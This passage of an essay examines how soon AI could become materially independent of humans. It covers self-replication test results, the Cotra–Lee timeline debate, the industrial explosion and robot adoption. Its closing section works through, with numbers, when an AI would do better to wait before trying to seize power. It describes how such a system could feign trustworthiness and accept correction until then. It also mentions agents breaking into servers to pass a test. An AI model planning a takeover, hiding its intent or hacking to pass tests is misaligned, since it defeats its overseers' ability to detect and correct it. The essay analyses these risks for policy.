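A program can therefore multiply extremely quickly, but only until it runs out of machines, because copying itself doesn't produce more chips. A large AI model also needs far more computing power than an ordinary worm, and chips of the kind it needs are mostly in data centres, where the owners pay for the electricity and may notice that something else is using it.

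The UK's AI Security Institute has tested AI models on the separate skills they would need to copy themselves to other computers without permission. The success rate rose from under 5% in 2023 to over 60% in 2025. The institute warns that success in these controlled, simplified tests does not mean that a model could replicate itself under real conditions, where defenders are watching. A model would also have to get through several stages in a complete attempt. If there were four stages and it passed each one 60% of the time, it would pass all four about 13% of the time.

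The tests measured models that are at least a year old, and agents broke into real servers in July 2026, so the 2025 figures are probably too low for today's models. But breaking into a server is easier than setting up a lasting copy of a large model and paying to run it. An escaped copy that managed this would be a loss of control even if it never used a robot.

### Ten years or fifty

Only material independence requires machines that can reproduce, by definition. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a conversation for the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Lee disagree about when to expect it. Cotra calls the milestone self-sufficient AI, meaning that if everyone died of a plague, the machines could keep the power plants running, repair whatever broke, and keep mining quartz and making it into chips so that the AI population kept growing.

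Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee differ first on why today's humanoid robots are not very useful. Companies already build thousands of them a year, perhaps tens of thousands. Cotra suspects that their software holds them back more than their bodies do, as she thinks it did with self-driving cars. If so, better AI could put a growing stock of existing robots to work almost at once. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it takes exactly the right force, and human hands are full of touch sensors that engineers can't match. A prototype may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can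 work for decades.

Cotra asks whether one could extrapolate from production doubling every year once a good enough robot exists. If factories build 10,000 robots in the first year, their total output reaches about 10 million by the end of the tenth year, passes 100 million in the fourteenth and passes a billion in the seventeenth. This fits Lee's guess that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots would take 10 to 20 years. Manufacturing therefore accounts for well under half of his fifty years. The rest is mostly time to develop a robot worth copying and to automate whatever it still can't do.

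The same numbers make Cotra's date look hard to meet. She believes that an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, which ten years of doubling could supply only if the robots already on sale are nearly good enough. She also considers another route, in which very intelligent systems direct laboratory work and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee has doubts about that too. When he asked Nick Bostrom how an AI could develop nanotechnology without years of trial and error, Bostrom suggested that it could pick designs that are bound to work even if some measurements are slightly off, just as toy bricks fit together without careful measuring. That might save some experiments, but somebody would first have to know which molecules fit together that reliably.

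Lee and Cotra also disagree about what machines could learn from the people who run the chip industry. Lee thinks that if all its employees vanished and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because the missing workers knew which settings each machine needed. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems will be better at working things out by reading and experimenting. Clara Collier, who moderates, adds that a shortage of trained people already holds back American chipmaking. Lee wonders whether the routine jobs in a fab are already automated, which would leave the unusual ones that robots find hardest.

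Cotra considers the stages between full dependence and full independence more relevant to policy. In one, people wearing head cameras and receiving instructions through earpieces do the jobs robots can't. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, if people were willing. He hopes they wouldn't be. He estimates that it would take perhaps tens of millions of people, compared with Cotra's estimate of thousands, because the remaining jobs are all over the world. For example, if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of the work, that person has to be in Chile.

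### The industrial explosion

Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the physical counterpart of an intelligence explosion, in which machines make more machines and output grows faster and faster. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide it into three successive phases: AI-directed human labour, autonomous machines that can replicate themselves, and atomically precise manufacturing of the kind Drexler proposed. They discuss a case for doubling times as short as a week, and the limits that natural resources would set.

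They also argue that the case for this kind of self-improvement is stronger in physical industry than in software. One likely reason is that builders can make a second robot factory by copying the first, without needing a new idea. The problem of ideas getting harder to find, which matters so much in software, therefore hardly arises.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the speed of such an explosion from official statistics. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do the cognitive work people do at a competitive cost, which he says it can't yet, and that there are no further inventions. His data are the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry uses. From these he calculates the fastest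 rate at which all the industries could grow together if they supplied one another and no longer needed human workers.

A small example shows why the answer is so high. Suppose 100 tonnes of machinery can make 80 tonnes of goods a year, and 10 tonnes of the machinery wear out in that time. If all the goods are new machines, the stock grows by 70% in a year and doubles in about 16 months. If people consume four-fifths of the goods, which is about the share they consume in today's economy, only 16 tonnes go into machinery, the stock grows by 6%, and doubling takes 12 years. People now have little reason to build many more factories because there would be nobody to work in them, but that would change if robots could do the work.

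Binder finds that a fully automated economy using American methods could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years counting construction time. If people consumed half the output, it would double every 20 months. Growth would be slower at first because robots and the tools to make them are scarce. Electricity generation would take about four years to double the first time and two years the second. Even so, robot production would reach tens of millions a year within several years.

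The calculation addresses the objection from economists that rapid growth needs a constant supply of new technology. It is less convincing about the chip supply chain. A table of the chip industry's spending on machinery doesn't show that one company makes all the EUV machines or that its staff take years to train. In reply to a related worry, Binder argues that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth. But lithography machines take time and skill to make, and a factory facing a three-year wait for one can't shorten it by paying more if every other factory is waiting too.

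He also argues that a few jobs machines can't do would matter little at first. If people must still do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen can switch to it, and production can grow twentyfold before workers run short. Lee's example of the mine in Chile is an objection, since workers freed in Ohio may not want to move there. The argument is only about growth. An economy that needed people for one task in twenty would still stop without them, so an industrial explosion can be well under way long before machines are independent.

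### Why robots spread slowly

Lee's main evidence against such speed is the slow spread of robots that already worked. Six years before his conversation with Cotra, he visited George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, though he suspects that repairs, the need for human help and thin profits have slowed their spread.

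Lee made the same mistake with Waymo, Google's self-driving car company. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, Lee (2025) recalls being excited by the May 2018 announcement that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet, because he had come to believe that large-scale use was close. In *Hardware is hard*, Lee (2025) recounts that Waymo still had no permission to serve Los Angeles airport in April 2025, so he took a shuttle to a car park and walked to its edge to get a ride.

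Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, first rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars in 2012. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, he writes that Waymo has a licence to operate about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, still a tiny share of the city's cars. Brooks thinks people confuse the time it takes to demonstrate a technology with the time it takes to deploy it. Even software usually needs 20 years or more to spread widely, he writes, and hardware needs longer. The technologies that reshaped the world economy, from electricity in the home to container shipping, each did so only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. Nautilus makes a similar objection to forecasts of vast robot workforces by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Nobody can expand production of one advanced machine without expanding production of all its components, and every step that needs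 people's approval is slow.

These cases are good evidence that a working prototype is a poor guide to next year's sales, but weaker evidence about robots in factories. A driverless taxi carries strangers through crowded streets and needs a city's permission, while a robot in a closed factory can drop things without hurting anyone. Delivering lunch also earns very little compared with making AI chips. And people did all the designing, repairing and negotiating in Brooks's examples, which is the work AI is supposed to take over. When a reader suggested to Brooks that the cycles are getting shorter, he replied that people made the same mistake about every earlier technology. His warning is fair, but it doesn't show that the cycles can't shorten.

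Binder accepts that slow adoption could delay the industrial explosion by a few years, but he considers this negligible compared with the uncertainty about whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. A delay of a few years would matter much more to Cotra's ten-year forecast.

Repair costs probably matter more than the robot's price. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would save about $5,000 a week and pay for itself in six weeks. If its elbow failed every week, as in one of Lee's examples, and each repair cost $4,000, the robot would take more than half a year to pay for itself. If each repair cost $6,000, it never would, however low its purchase price. Lee adds that a simpler machine bolted to the floor, with a person bringing it parts, can often do 90% of a job more cheaply. Companies would then keep the person because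 that is more profitable.

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what would settle their dispute. Both would watch the number of humanoid robots, their cost and the quality of their hands. Lee thinks cheap, reliable robots would show he is wrong even if their hands were poor, since people could redesign other machines with bigger knobs.

### Would a dependent system wait?

Cotra thinks AI systems would have to be self-sufficient to carry out human extinction, because they would soon stop working without people to maintain them. In 2011, Munkittrick found this kind of dependence reassuring. But it might only give a system a reason to behave well until robots could replace people.

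Whether an AI system would do better to wait before trying to take power depends on how likely its developers are to stop it in the meantime. Suppose a system could try now, with a 10% chance of success, or in ten years, when it no longer needs people, with a 60% chance. If there is a 5% chance each year that its developers replace it or discover its plans, it has about a 60% chance of lasting the ten years. Waiting then gives it about a 36% chance of success, compared with 10% now. If the yearly risk is 20%, it has only an 11% chance of lasting, and waiting gives it about a 6% chance of success, so it would do better to act at once, even though it would probably fail.

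AI companies often replace their models within months, which would put the yearly risk far above 20%. A model that cared only about its own future would therefore have little reason to wait ten years. One that expected its successors to want the same things would lose less by waiting, because a successor could act in its place. In this example, better security makes waiting more attractive by lowering the chance that an early attempt succeeds, but less attractive by raising the chance of discovery.

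All this assumes a system that plans years ahead, and the argument about instrumental goals doesn't imply that every capable AI will seek power. Needing people in ten years' time wouldn't restrain agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face to pass a test, so AI's dependence on people offers little protection against accidents.

A system can need chipmakers without having to obey them, and human rulers have long been in a similar position. Binder points out that needing citizens as taxpayers and soldiers has helped make governments answerable to them. Rulers who live on oil revenue can often ignore their people, and a fully automated economy could give every government that freedom, even if the machines obeyed their government perfectly.

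People would find it hard to tell if a system had decided to wait, because it would do its work, accept correction and help to build robots, as a trustworthy system would. Cotra would therefore like someone to map the whole chain that keeps AI running and track how many people it needs. She guesses that it needs tens of millions today. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a few people who were coerced or chose to help could be enough to keep the machines going.
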